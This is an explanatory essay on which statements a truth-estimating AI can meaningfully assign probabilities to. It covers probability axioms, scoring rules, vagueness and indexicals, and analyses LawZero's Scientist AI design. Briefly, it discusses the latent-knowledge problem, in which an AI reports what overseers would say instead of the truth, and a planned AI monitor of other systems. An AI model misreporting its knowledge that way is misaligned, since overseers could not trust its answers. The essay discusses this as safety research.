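# Which statements can a truth-estimating AI meaningfully assign probabilities to

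## What it takes for a statement to have a probability of being true

A truth-estimating AI is a system that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true, as a number between 0 and 1. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from LawZero, the research organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output 0.05. Ordinary language models also compute probabilities, but LawZero points out that these measure how likely one piece of text is to follow another. A model might assign a high probability to somebody writing the Montreal sentence, but that probability would not be a forecast of the weather.

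The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes roughly three things that philosophers mean by "probability". The first is the support that a body of evidence gives to a claim. The second is a person's degree of confidence, or credence. The third is a physical tendency, such as that of a radium atom to decay, which exists whatever anyone thinks about it. The 0.05 fits the first two, because it is a credence that the system derives from its data. It is not a simple frequency, because 1 January 2030 comes only once, though the record of past Januaries is good evidence.

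The number must also be an estimate of something. *Probability, logic, and probability logic* (2001) describes a view on which probabilities are estimates of truth values, where 1 is true and 0 is false. The Montreal statement will turn out to have one of these values on the day, and 0.05 is an estimate of that value made several years earlier. Many sentences have no truth value, which is why Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that each statement in their Scientist AI design "asserts a property of the world that is either true or false".

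### Sentences, propositions and truth conditions

A sentence is a string of words in some language, so "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and its French translation are different sentences. A proposition is what a speaker says with a sentence on a particular occasion, and other people can believe, doubt or deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) illustrates the difference with an example. Smith looks out of a window in London and believes that it is raining. Ramirez, in Madrid, relies on yesterday's weather report and also believes that it is raining, but it is sunny there. Both would use the same sentence, but Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they cannot believe the same proposition.

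The truth conditions of a statement are how the world must be for it to be true. For the Montreal forecast to be true, rain must fall in the city at some time from one midnight to the next, local time. Anyone can understand that condition without knowing whether the world will meet it. The truth value, which is true in Smith's case and false in Ramirez's, depends on whether the world actually meets the condition.

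Probability theory needs truth conditions in a slightly more abstract form, stated in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, specified in every detail. A statement's truth conditions divide the worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false, and many philosophers identify the proposition with the set of worlds where it is true. The proposition's probability is the share of the total weight assigned to the worlds in that set.

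### The axioms of probability

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933. In the version for sentences that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, they are:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every statement A.
2. P(T) = 1 for every logical truth T.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are logically incompatible.

These rules require a collection of statements that contains "not A" whenever it contains A, and contains "A and B" and "A or B" whenever it contains both A and B. In the version for sets of worlds, "not A" is the set of all worlds outside A, "A and B" is the set of worlds in both A and B, and "A or B" is the set of worlds in at least one of them.

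A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.05 is committed to giving no rain 0.95. "It will rain or it will not rain" is a logical truth, so axiom 2 gives it probability 1. Its two halves are incompatible, so by axiom 3 their probabilities add up to 1. This derivation assumes that in every world exactly one of the statement and its negation is true. If it were possible for neither to be true, some of the probability would presumably belong to that outcome, but the axioms assign all of it to the other two.

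Updating on new evidence uses the probability of a conjunction, since the probability of A given B is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Suppose, with invented figures for Montreal, that worlds fall into four groups: rain and a noon temperature above freezing (0.04), rain and frost (0.01), no rain and a noon temperature above freezing (0.16), and no rain and frost (0.79). The probability of rain is then 0.05. Someone who learns that the noon temperature is above freezing can discard the worlds with frost. The remaining worlds have a total probability of 0.20, so the probability of rain rises to 0.04/0.20, which is also 0.20. This calculation only makes sense if each sentence sorts worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false.

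### Three tests

The probability axioms relate probabilities to one another but don't determine which statements can have them. Three tests help identify those statements. The statement must pick out a set of possible worlds, the facts must be able to settle a bet on it, and a scoring rule must be able to score the probability assigned to it.

#### Possible worlds

"Hello!" picks out no set of worlds, because no possible state of the world would make it true. LawZero treats "Red is the best color" in much the same way. The sentence has the grammar of a claim, but LawZero reads it as an expression of the speaker's preference. The Montreal forecast does pick out a set of worlds, once someone decides whether freezing rain counts. That decision matters because Montreal can get freezing rain in January. With the invented figures above, excluding the worlds with freezing rain would lower the probability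 from 0.05 to 0.04, even though the expected weather is the same.

Mathematical statements qualify, but awkwardly. Whether the trillion-trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7 does not vary from world to world, so the set of worlds where the statement is true contains either every world or none, and under the axioms its probability must be 1 or 0. A forecaster who cannot compute the digit would sensibly answer 0.1. The statement has a truth value, and 0.1 is a fair estimate of it. The two answers differ because the axioms idealise the forecaster as having already worked out everything that follows from the definition of pi, and this forecaster has not.

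#### Bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the bets the person would accept. In the usual modern form, giving rain a probability of 0.05 means you would either buy or sell, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise.

This definition supports an argument for the axioms. Suppose you price the rain ticket at 5 cents and the no-rain ticket at 90 cents, and a bettor buys both. One ticket has to pay out, so you collect 95 cents, pay a dollar, and lose 5 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anyone whose prices break the axioms is open to a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses the less famous converse, that anyone whose prices obey the axioms is not. Without the converse, people who obey the axioms might be just as exploitable as those who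 break them.

The sure loss depends on one of the tickets paying. If the statement could turn out neither true nor false, so that neither ticket pays, you would keep the 95 cents and the loss is no longer certain. Prices that add up to less than a dollar may then be sensible. The bettor could insist on refunds for such cases, but the prices would then measure your confidence in rain *given that* the question has an answer, which is a different quantity.

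Later accounts ask only which price a person regards as fair for a bet, so nobody has to place it. One reason is that the winnings may be useless even when the proposition is clear enough. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain bet on the end of the world and stood to win a million pounds. Another reason is that placing a bet can change how likely the outcome is, as when a large stake on sleeping well keeps the bettor awake.

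#### Scores

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the truth value is known. Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau often found it easier to predict how a forecast would affect their score than to predict the weather, so they hedged. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give them no reason to hedge.

For a statement that is either true or false, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the Brier score as (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. It is a penalty, so lower is better. If it rains in Montreal, the forecast of 0.05 costs (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. If it stays dry, the cost is (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles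 both figures and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

Now let q be the forecaster's real credence and p the number the forecaster reports. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p. The squared difference is zero when p equals q and positive everywhere else, so an honest report has the lowest expected penalty, and no other report ties with it. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on the same result. For a forecaster whose real credence is 0.05, the figures come out like this:

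| Reported probability | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0500 |
| 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 0.20 | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.0700 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between p and y. The same forecaster would then expect a penalty of 0.05 + 0.9p and would do best by reporting zero. Waghmare and Ziegel call a rule strictly proper when only the honest report minimises the expected penalty. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

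A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since it sometimes rains after an honest forecast of 0.05. Skill becomes clearer over many forecasts. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster's average penalty was 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.42 for forecasting 0.3 every time. Each of those ten penalties was calculated using a truth value, y, so the formula can't score a forecast for a statement that has no truth value.

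The three tests can give different results. The claim that rain fell on 1 January 1030 on the ground where Montreal now stands picks out a set of worlds as clearly as the forecast for 2030 does, but no bookmaker will ever pay out on it and no one will ever score it. It would be odd to deny it a probability for that reason, so the betting and scoring tests are more plausible if they require only that the facts fix a result, whether or not anyone can find it out. The opposite case, in which a statement seems to pass only the betting and scoring tests, is more likely to mislead. A bookmaker can take bets on "Red is the best color" by announcing that a poll will decide it. The bets can then be settled and the forecasts scored, but both depend on the outcome of the poll, so the probability belongs to a proposition about the poll. Any resolution rule, a procedure that someone fixes in advance for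 deciding whether a statement counts as true, can replace one proposition with another in this way.

### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

A statement is determinate if the facts and the meaning of its words together make it either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives an example of a question that had an answer before anyone could find it. Murder inquiries sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints, which made some of those cases decidable. The twin's guilt was determinate all along. The entry contrasts this with a riddle: if you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? A full medical report would not help, and the statement that he was decapitated seems indeterminate. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, writing in 1902,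 attributed this sort of uncertainty to the fact that "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate".

A probability alone does not show whether the uncertainty comes from missing evidence or imprecise language. Someone might assign 0.5 to both "This coin landed heads" and "The man was decapitated". Looking at the coin would move the first probability to 0 or 1, but it is hard to say what would move the second. Imprecise language does not always create uncertainty, however. Milne (2008), in *Bets and Boundaries*, observes that people can be certain about events they describe in vague terms and uncertain about events they specify exactly. The hard case for probability, which Milne takes up, is imprecision that no possible evidence would remove.

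A truth-estimating AI would also miss answers if it were too quick to decide that a question has none. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can locate a snake's tail by tracing down from the end of the rib cage, even though "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds like a question without an answer.

There are three standard responses when a statement seems to lack a truth value. The first is that the statement is true or false, but we cannot find out which. The second adds a third truth value, or a range of truth values between 0 and 1. Under the third, supervaluation, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of completing the meaning or the facts, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

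Williams (2016) argues in *Probability and nonclassical logic* that anyone who questions classical logic must also question standard probability theory. In *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics*, Williams gives a more general rule that rational credences are weighted averages of the truth values statements might have. These averages coincide with ordinary probabilities when the only truth values are 1 and 0.

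Suppose a forecaster gives weight 0.05 to A's being true, 0.85 to its being false and 0.10 to its being in between. If there is always a hidden fact, the 0.10 must be divided between true and false, and the axioms still hold. If the in-between cases have the value 0.5, the credence in A is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. On the usual many-valued rule, "A or not A" takes the higher value of its two halves, so it averages only 0.95, where axiom 2 requires 1. Supervaluation, as Williams notes, allows gaps while largely keeping classical logic, so "A or not A" stays at 1. But if a gap counts as 0, A gets 0.05 and "not A" gets 0.85. Axiom 3 requires these to sum to 1, and they fall short by 0.10, the weight of the gap.

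## How the Scientist AI design sorts valid statements from invalid ones

The Scientist AI design tries to solve problems posed in two works from 2021. In *Truthful AI*, Owain Evans and colleagues argued that AI systems should meet a stricter standard than people do, and avoid careless falsehoods as well as lies. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to get an AI to report what it has worked out about the world when its human overseers cannot check the answer. If the overseers train the system on questions they can check, it could do equally well by reporting its own picture of the world or by predicting what they would say. The difference matters only on questions where the overseers are wrong, and the training gives no useful guidance on those.

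Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed the Scientist AI in February 2025 as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. The formal paper followed in mid-2026. The motivation, according to LawZero's press release of 2 July 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, is that systems that learn by imitating people and optimising for outcomes can become goal-directed without anyone intending it. Much of the design therefore aims to let the AI learn from human writing without learning to write like a human, and separating valid statements from invalid ones is part of that effort.

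### Statement-variables

Bengio and colleagues start with an enormous set of statements in natural language, mathematics and computer code. Each statement names a variable, which they call a statement-variable, that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For example, "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" names a variable whose value nobody knows yet. Combining statements with "not" and "and" produces further statements, including those with "or", since "A or B" means "not (not-A and not-B)". The collection therefore has the structure that the probability axioms require.

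A query to the Predictor, the part of the system that returns probabilities, contains a statement, y, and a context, x. The output, Q(y | x), is the Predictor's estimate of the probability that y is true, given that x is true.

The design represents each statement as a variable with only two possible values, true and false, so it must exclude statements that are neither. It does this by requiring a valid statement to assert a property of the world. The paper gives "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" as examples of strings that fail this requirement. Adding context can often turn an invalid string into a valid statement. "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua uttered Hello!", and the paper rewrites the second example in two ways, as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" and as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'".

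These two rewrites are not equivalent. Someone might praise red to please a child who has just painted a red house, while privately preferring green. The quotation would then be true and the statement about preference false. A data collector can also observe the quotation, whereas Bengio and colleagues class people's thoughts, beliefs and intentions as unobservable, so we can only infer how probable they are. Preferences presumably belong in the same class. The two rewrites fit together most naturally if the quotation goes into the training data and the preference is one possible explanation of it.

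### Turning raw text into records

Bengio and colleagues call the process of turning raw sources into valid records contextualization. Each record is either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations include only direct measurements, the results of completed computations, and proven statements. Factual syntax is a format reserved for these observations and for hypotheses about the world. A communication act records that a named source said or wrote something, along with the venue and date. Anything that does not clearly qualify as a factual observation, including most ordinary text, becomes a communication act.

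For example, the Flat Earth Society states in its FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record contains only the fact that the society stated this in 2025. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI* that even a false statement contains something true, namely that a particular source made it at a particular time. Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun goes around the Earth, but a record that he wrote this is good evidence about ancient astronomy.

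This care is needed because the system will update its probabilities on the records, which means treating them as certain. The probability of A given A is always 1. If "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" entered the data as a factual observation, its correctly calculated probability would be 1, and no number of satellite photographs could lower it. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that every record is true, and converting statements into communication acts is supposed to make that assumption reasonable.

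Which records should get factual syntax is not always obvious. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, though strictly it is a conclusion from many measurements rather than a measured value, a computation or a proof. LawZero also counts "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Yet Bengio and colleagues also say that scientific theories enter the data as communication acts when people communicate them, so that the current consensus does not bind the system. They allow the designers of the process to give some scientific statements a factual meaning, so someone has to decide when a theory is well enough established. That decision matters because a theory given factual status has probability 1 for as long as it stays in the dataset.

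### The posterior as the training target

Once the records are in place, Bengio and colleagues define the right answer to each query using Bayes' rule. They begin with a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world. A causal model is something like a program that specifies how each variable depends on others and on chance. The prior is meant to be neutral between possible outcomes, and their example is one that gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. Conditioning the prior on the dataset, Dₙ, produces the posterior, Pₙ:

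Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The training objective has to be zero when the Predictor's answers match this posterior on every query and greater than zero otherwise. Like a strictly proper scoring rule, it gives the best possible result to only one set of answers. But a scoring rule compares a forecast with what happened, while this objective compares the Predictor's answers with what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the prior and the records. That conclusion can be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and by "honest" they mean that the answer depends only on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on any effect the answer might have. They also accept that nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so a real Predictor would only approximate it.

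### The truth of each claim as a latent variable

If nearly all the records are communication acts, a system that fits them well might become very good at predicting what people say without estimating whether it is true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a query involves a source asserting a claim, the system include the claim's truth among its latent variables, which are unobserved quantities it infers to explain the record. For the record "Author A wrote X", the system must include the variable "X is true". A component called the Explainer, which proposes statements that might help answer a query, can add other variables, such as statements about the author's motives.

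Here is how such a variable might work, with invented figures. A chemist reports that a certain compound kills a certain bacterium. Before the report, the probability that it does is 0.2. The chemist would publish such a report with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. After the report, the probability of the claim is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

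The probability rises to 0.9 if a second, equally reliable chemist independently reports the same result, but it should stay at 0.6 if the second report merely copies the first. Fornasiere and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a case where people flood the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to say so with every copy. A system with contextualized data would learn more about the people posting the text, and need not change the probability it gives to the Earth being flat. This depends on the system recognising the copies, since if it mistook the copied chemistry report for an independent one, it would wrongly raise the probability to 0.9. The record includes source, venue and date partly so that the system can judge each source's reliability.

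The latent variable also has to earn its place by predicting further records. After two independent reports, the probability that a third independent chemist would report the same result is

(0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.55.

This is an application of the law of total probability, under which the probability of an event is its average probability across the latent variable's possible values, weighted by how likely each value is. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of this kind of consistency in language models, points out that a predictor that violates this law gives answers that depend on how one divides the question. If the Predictor gave 0.7 when asked directly about the third chemist and 0.55 when it used the latent variable, at least one answer would be wrong. The training objective penalises such mismatches.

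Requiring a truth variable for every asserted claim might discourage imitation. A model that learns to continue chemistry articles does best by writing what chemists tend to write, including anything they write to impress reviewers or defend an earlier result. It never has to separate whether a compound works from what chemists say about it. The Predictor has one variable for "Author A wrote that the compound works" and another for "The compound works", and training adjusts the second according to how well it explains the first. The requirement also gives the Predictor practice with factual syntax in every field. Without it, factual syntax would rarely appear in data on history or politics, where there are few direct measurements, and the Predictor might not learn how to answer questions in that syntax.

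None of this guarantees that the variable "The compound works" has its intended meaning. It could behave like "Experts believe that the compound works", which would agree with it on most of the data. This is the problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised. Bengio and colleagues give two arguments for expecting the variable to take the intended meaning. First, a single fact about the compound can explain journal articles, patents and laboratory measurements in many languages, whereas an explanation in terms of what people say has to account for each source separately. Second, the prior favours short descriptions, and a variable with an unintended meaning would need a longer one to fit all the paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements that involve the same words.

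These arguments are plausible for chemistry, where experts and instruments sometimes disagree and instrument readings are recorded separately. They are weaker for subjects where almost all the data are things people say. Bengio and colleagues call them premises that need testing, and they suggest tests such as comparing the Predictor's answers to "x" and "A said x", or to the same claim in two languages. They say the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

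### The objection from contested claims

Bengio and colleagues raise the objection that their own procedure, contextualization, seems to require a philosophical position on whether moral sentences can be true or false. Treating "Torture is wrong" as a claim with a truth value assumes that moral sentences state facts. Treating it like "Red is the best color" assumes non-cognitivism, the view that moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval and are neither true nor false. Both positions are controversial, and a system meant to be neutral should not have to adopt either one to read its training data.

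Under the Scientist AI design, the system doesn't have to settle whether a moral claim is true. The record would be "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'", and everyone agrees that A either said this or did not. The system can learn from the record, for instance about A's upbringing or politics, whether or not the moral claim itself can be true or false. LawZero likewise says that contested claims enter the dataset only as facts about who said what.

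This reply seems right about the records themselves, as long as they are quotations. But Bengio and colleagues also describe the records as "agent A asserts x", which is a stronger claim. A recording can establish that A uttered certain words. But if asserting means putting something forward as true, non-cognitivists and their opponents disagree about whether A asserted anything by uttering them. Some non-cognitivists use "assert" more loosely, for any sincere sentence of the right grammatical form. In that sense A does assert that torture is wrong, but it doesn't follow that there is a truth value to estimate.

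The requirement about latent variables applies only when a source asserts a claim, so the design needs a record of whether A asserted something. According to LawZero, each communication act carries a note of whether the speaker is making a claim. A person or program has to fill in that note. The following table shows what depends on it.

| Utterance | Record in the data | Is the speaker making a claim? | Latent truth variable |
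|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello!" | A said "Hello!" | No | None |
| "Red is the best color" | A said "Red is the best color" | Not really, according to Bengio and colleagues | None for the sentence, perhaps one for A's preference |
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" | A said "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" | Yes | "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" |
| "Torture is wrong" | A said "Torture is wrong" | Philosophers disagree | Depends on the answer |

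If the note for "Torture is wrong" is yes, the Explainer has to add the sentence's truth as a latent variable that can only be 0 or 1. The system's model of the world then includes an answer to the moral question, even if the Predictor gives neither value a probability of 1. If the note is no, there is no such variable, and the system handles the sentence as non-cognitivists would recommend. The reply therefore delays the philosophical choice until after the record is made, but the choice still has to be made before training.

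Bengio and colleagues already make choices of this kind, such as excluding "Red is the best color." The sentence has the grammar of a claim, but they think it really expresses a preference. Most people would probably agree, though some philosophers think that judgements of taste are true or false relative to a person's standards. Non-cognitivists, meanwhile, say about "Torture is wrong" more or less what Bengio and colleagues say about red. The paper gives no criterion for deciding when a sentence that looks like a claim really expresses a preference. Without one, the main difference between the two cases seems to be that fewer people would object to excluding the sentence about red.

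### Asking the question in factual syntax

The same choice comes up when someone uses the system. Questions in communication-act syntax only reveal what people would say, so a user who wants to know about the world has to ask in factual syntax. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should accept only questions in factual syntax. A user who enters "Torture is wrong" in factual syntax is asking about torture, not about anyone's opinion of it, and the system has to accept or reject the question.

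Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor as a function that returns a number between 0 and 1 for every query in its range. The surrounding software can withhold that number and return a special symbol, "noprediction", instead. In the formal paper, it does this when releasing the number would raise the probability of some harmful event by too much. This tests whether an answer is dangerous, so a meaningless answer might easily pass. Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining when the data only weakly fix what a statement means. This might exclude a sentence full of rare words, but it might not exclude "Torture is wrong", a common sentence that has many paraphrases and translations and about as many connections to other sentences as any scientific claim.

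A user could instead ask what people think. "Most ethicists say that torture is wrong" is a factual claim about ethicists, and the Predictor could estimate its probability from surveys and publications. But this is a different question from whether torture is wrong, and users might not always be able to ask it. Fornasiere and colleagues propose a second restriction on the public version, that users cannot ask about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to synthesise LSD. Read literally, the restriction would also cover what an ethicist would say about torture.

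### A guarantee for determinate claims only

Bengio and colleagues do not claim that the Scientist AI would discover moral truths. They say that if contested statements do have truth values, the system is not guaranteed to converge on the right ones, much as human scientists are not. They conclude that their accuracy argument provides guarantees only for determinate claims.

This is a reasonable limit, but it is hard for users to apply. A user sees 0.05 for rain in Montreal and, say, 0.97 for "Torture is wrong". They can't tell from the numbers that the guarantee covers the first and may not cover the second. They would have to know already which statements are determinate, and people don't know that in the disputed cases.

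The mathematics also doesn't show whether a variable corresponds to anything in the world. Once a sentence has a variable, the prior and the records produce a posterior probability for it either way. Bengio and colleagues note that a statement such as "the posterior probability of y is below 0.5" is a determinate mathematical claim even when y is about something unobservable, like a person's intentions. They need this for their accuracy argument, because the Predictor's estimate of the posterior can then be right or wrong even if nobody ever learns whether y is true. This seems fine for intentions, since people do have them. But the calculation would be equally determinate if y were "Torture is wrong" and non-cognitivism were correct. The Predictor could then match its training target perfectly even though there would be no fact about whether torture is wrong for the number to estimate. What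 the number would depend on is determined partly by whether moral facts help to explain what people say about morality.

If the procedure wrongly gives a truth variable to a sentence that has no truth value, no observation will reveal the error, and the Predictor can still be perfectly consistent. Observation can reveal most of the system's other mistakes, as when later weather reports show that the Predictor was overconfident about rain. Leaving out a sentence that does have a truth value is easier to notice because the user gets no answer, but the user then misses help the system might have given.

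### Requirements without an algorithm

Bengio and colleagues say they specify contextualization only as a set of requirements, not as a completed algorithm. The requirements are that each record is of exactly one kind, communication acts name their sources, unclear cases default to communication acts, and the Predictor trains only on these records. A program could meet all of these requirements and still have no good way to tell when somebody is making a claim.

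That is hard even for ordinary statements. A lawyer who says "My client was in Toronto that night" is making a claim, while an actor who speaks the same line in a play is not. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a hailstorm is claiming that the weather is bad. Recording statements as communication acts by default keeps the records accurate in all of these cases, because the person did say the words. But the default does not settle whether to add a truth variable, or which one. Adding "The weather was lovely" during the hailstorm would give the Predictor strange evidence to explain, although it could perhaps learn that people are often sarcastic about hail.

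Any real version would have to sort a vast amount of text automatically, and a language model would be an obvious tool. Bengio and colleagues say the Predictor should not start out as an ordinary pre-trained language model, but their requirements do not seem to rule out using one to prepare the data. The language model would probably handle actors' lines and sarcasm fairly well. It would have to sort sentences like "Torture is wrong" according to either its designers' instructions or tendencies it learned in training, and either way, its sorting would determine which moral sentences got truth variables.

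Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to produce some errors but hope they will be rare. They recommend checks on data quality and, where safety is at stake, more uncertainty and more abstention. Those measures suit occasional errors, like a wrong date or a misread measurement. A policy of always or never marking moral sentences as claims would affect all such sentences in the same way, so a check for unusual records would not flag it. The tests they propose for the Predictor, such as comparing "x" with "A said x", could show whether it distinguishes the two formats, but not whether x should have had a truth variable.

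LawZero does not appear to have published a sorting procedure since the paper came out. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article from 10 November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system's first job will be to watch other AI systems and estimate the probability that one of their actions would cause harm. Even for this first product, someone will have to define "harm", a contested word, before the Predictor can estimate that probability.

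## Statements with "I", "here" and "now"

Someone who works at an office can easily check the statement "The office is closed today", but the sentence alone is neither true nor false because it doesn't specify an office or a day. Words such as "I", "here", "now" and "today" are indexicals, which means that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. They are common in the text that a truth-estimating AI learns from and in the questions that users ask it. Replacing an indexical with a name, a place or a date usually produces an ordinary statement that the AI can assign a probability to. In a few cases, the replacement leaves out what the speaker wanted to know.

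### Character and content

The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning in an indexical. Its character is its fixed meaning in the language, which for "I" is roughly the rule that the word refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is what it contributes to the proposition on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives the example of Mary and John each saying "I am a philosopher". The sentence has the same character both times, but its content differs because "I" refers to a different person, so Mary's statement could be true even if John's is false.

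In Kaplan's theory, a context supplies at least a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world. The character of a sentence works like a function that takes a context and returns a proposition. This differs from the ambiguity of a word like "bank", which has several meanings, because "I" has only one meaning even though it can refer to billions of people.

Suppose Ana, a receptionist at a dental practice in Montreal, writes "The office is closed today" on 24 June 2026, a public holiday in Quebec. "Today" and the present tense of "is" both become 24 June 2026. "The office" is not strictly an indexical, but it depends on context in much the same way, and it becomes the practice where Ana works. The rewritten statement is "Ana's dental practice in Montreal is closed on 24 June 2026", which is true and will stay true. A colleague at the Toronto branch could write the same original sentence that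 morning and be wrong, since Ontario does not have the holiday, but the rewritten version of that claim would name the Toronto branch.

The source, venue and timestamp in the Scientist AI's communication acts supply most of what this rewriting needs, but not all of it. "Here" can mean this room or this country. "That" depends on what the speaker pointed at or had in mind, and philosophers disagree about which of these matters. Even "today" can't always be replaced with the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the sentence "Today we ride in automobiles rather than in horse-drawn carriages", where "today" means the present era rather than a single day.

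### Why a fixed dataset needs dates

Each statement-variable in the design that Bengio and colleagues describe has a single value. Suppose the dataset includes the factual observations "The office is closed today" from 24 June and "The office is not closed today" from 25 June. Both were accurate when made, but the second negates the first, so the axioms give their conjunction a probability of 0. Conditioning on the dataset would then mean dividing by zero, and the posterior would be undefined for every query, even those unrelated to offices. If each observation includes its date, the two concern different days and don't conflict.

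Users' questions need dates too. The Predictor is stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current query. Once trained, it would give "The office is closed today" the same probability every day. Giving a dated statement the same probability every day is harmless, because its truth value doesn't change.

It might seem that a system could avoid the problem by updating its beliefs every day, but the standard Bayesian rule doesn't allow this. Suppose that on Monday a system is certain of A, "It is Monday", so P(A) = 1. For any later observation B with a probability above zero, P(A and B) = P(B), and therefore

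P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B) = 1.

The system could read Tuesday's newspaper and remain certain that it was Monday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains that the rule suits hypotheses whose truth value stays constant while evidence accumulates, such as that the atomic number of lead is 82. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's more flexible rule, which allows for uncertain evidence, also fails when truth values change.

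Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Namjoong Kim matches a person's credence on Thursday that "it rained yesterday" to their credence on Wednesday that "it is raining today". Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham instead carry over the person's credence that "it rains on Wednesday", a statement whose truth value does not change, and work out their other credences from it. Michael Titelbaum carries over a credence in a statement only if the person is certain, at both the earlier and the later time, that its truth value does not change between them.

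Time-stamping resembles Halpern and Meacham's approach and works well for stored records. But to infer "It is raining now" from "It rains on Wednesday", you also have to know that today is Wednesday, which no collection of dated statements implies.

### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper. He came to believe "I am making a mess", and he stopped to straighten the sack in his own cart.

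Replacing "I" with "John Perry" gives "John Perry is making a mess", which has the right truth value but doesn't explain why he stopped. If he had forgotten his own name, he could have believed it and kept walking, and everyone else in the shop could have believed it without looking in their own carts. A longer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi", has the same problem, because he would still have to believe that *he* was that philosopher. And if he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead, the rewritten statement would be false even though he was making a mess.

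The same thing happens with time. Perry imagines a professor who knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon. At noon he is sitting still in his office, and then he suddenly gets up because he realises that the meeting starts *now*. His belief that it starts at noon has not changed.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives a case designed to show that these people's ignorance need not come from missing an ordinary piece of information, such as what the clock on the wall says. Two gods live in the same world and know every proposition that is true of it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Each would learn something by finding out, even though he already knows every fact about the world.

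Lewis concludes that the objects of belief should be properties that people ascribe to themselves, such as living on the tallest mountain. An equivalent formulation uses centred worlds, which are possible worlds together with a position in them, usually a time and an individual. The gods' world contains a centre for each god, and each god might give each centre a credence of 1/2. An ordinary proposition is true at both centres or at neither, so the gods' credence in it is 1 or 0. "I live on the tallest mountain" is true at only one centre, so its credence is 1/2. The axioms work as before, with the weights now on centred worlds.

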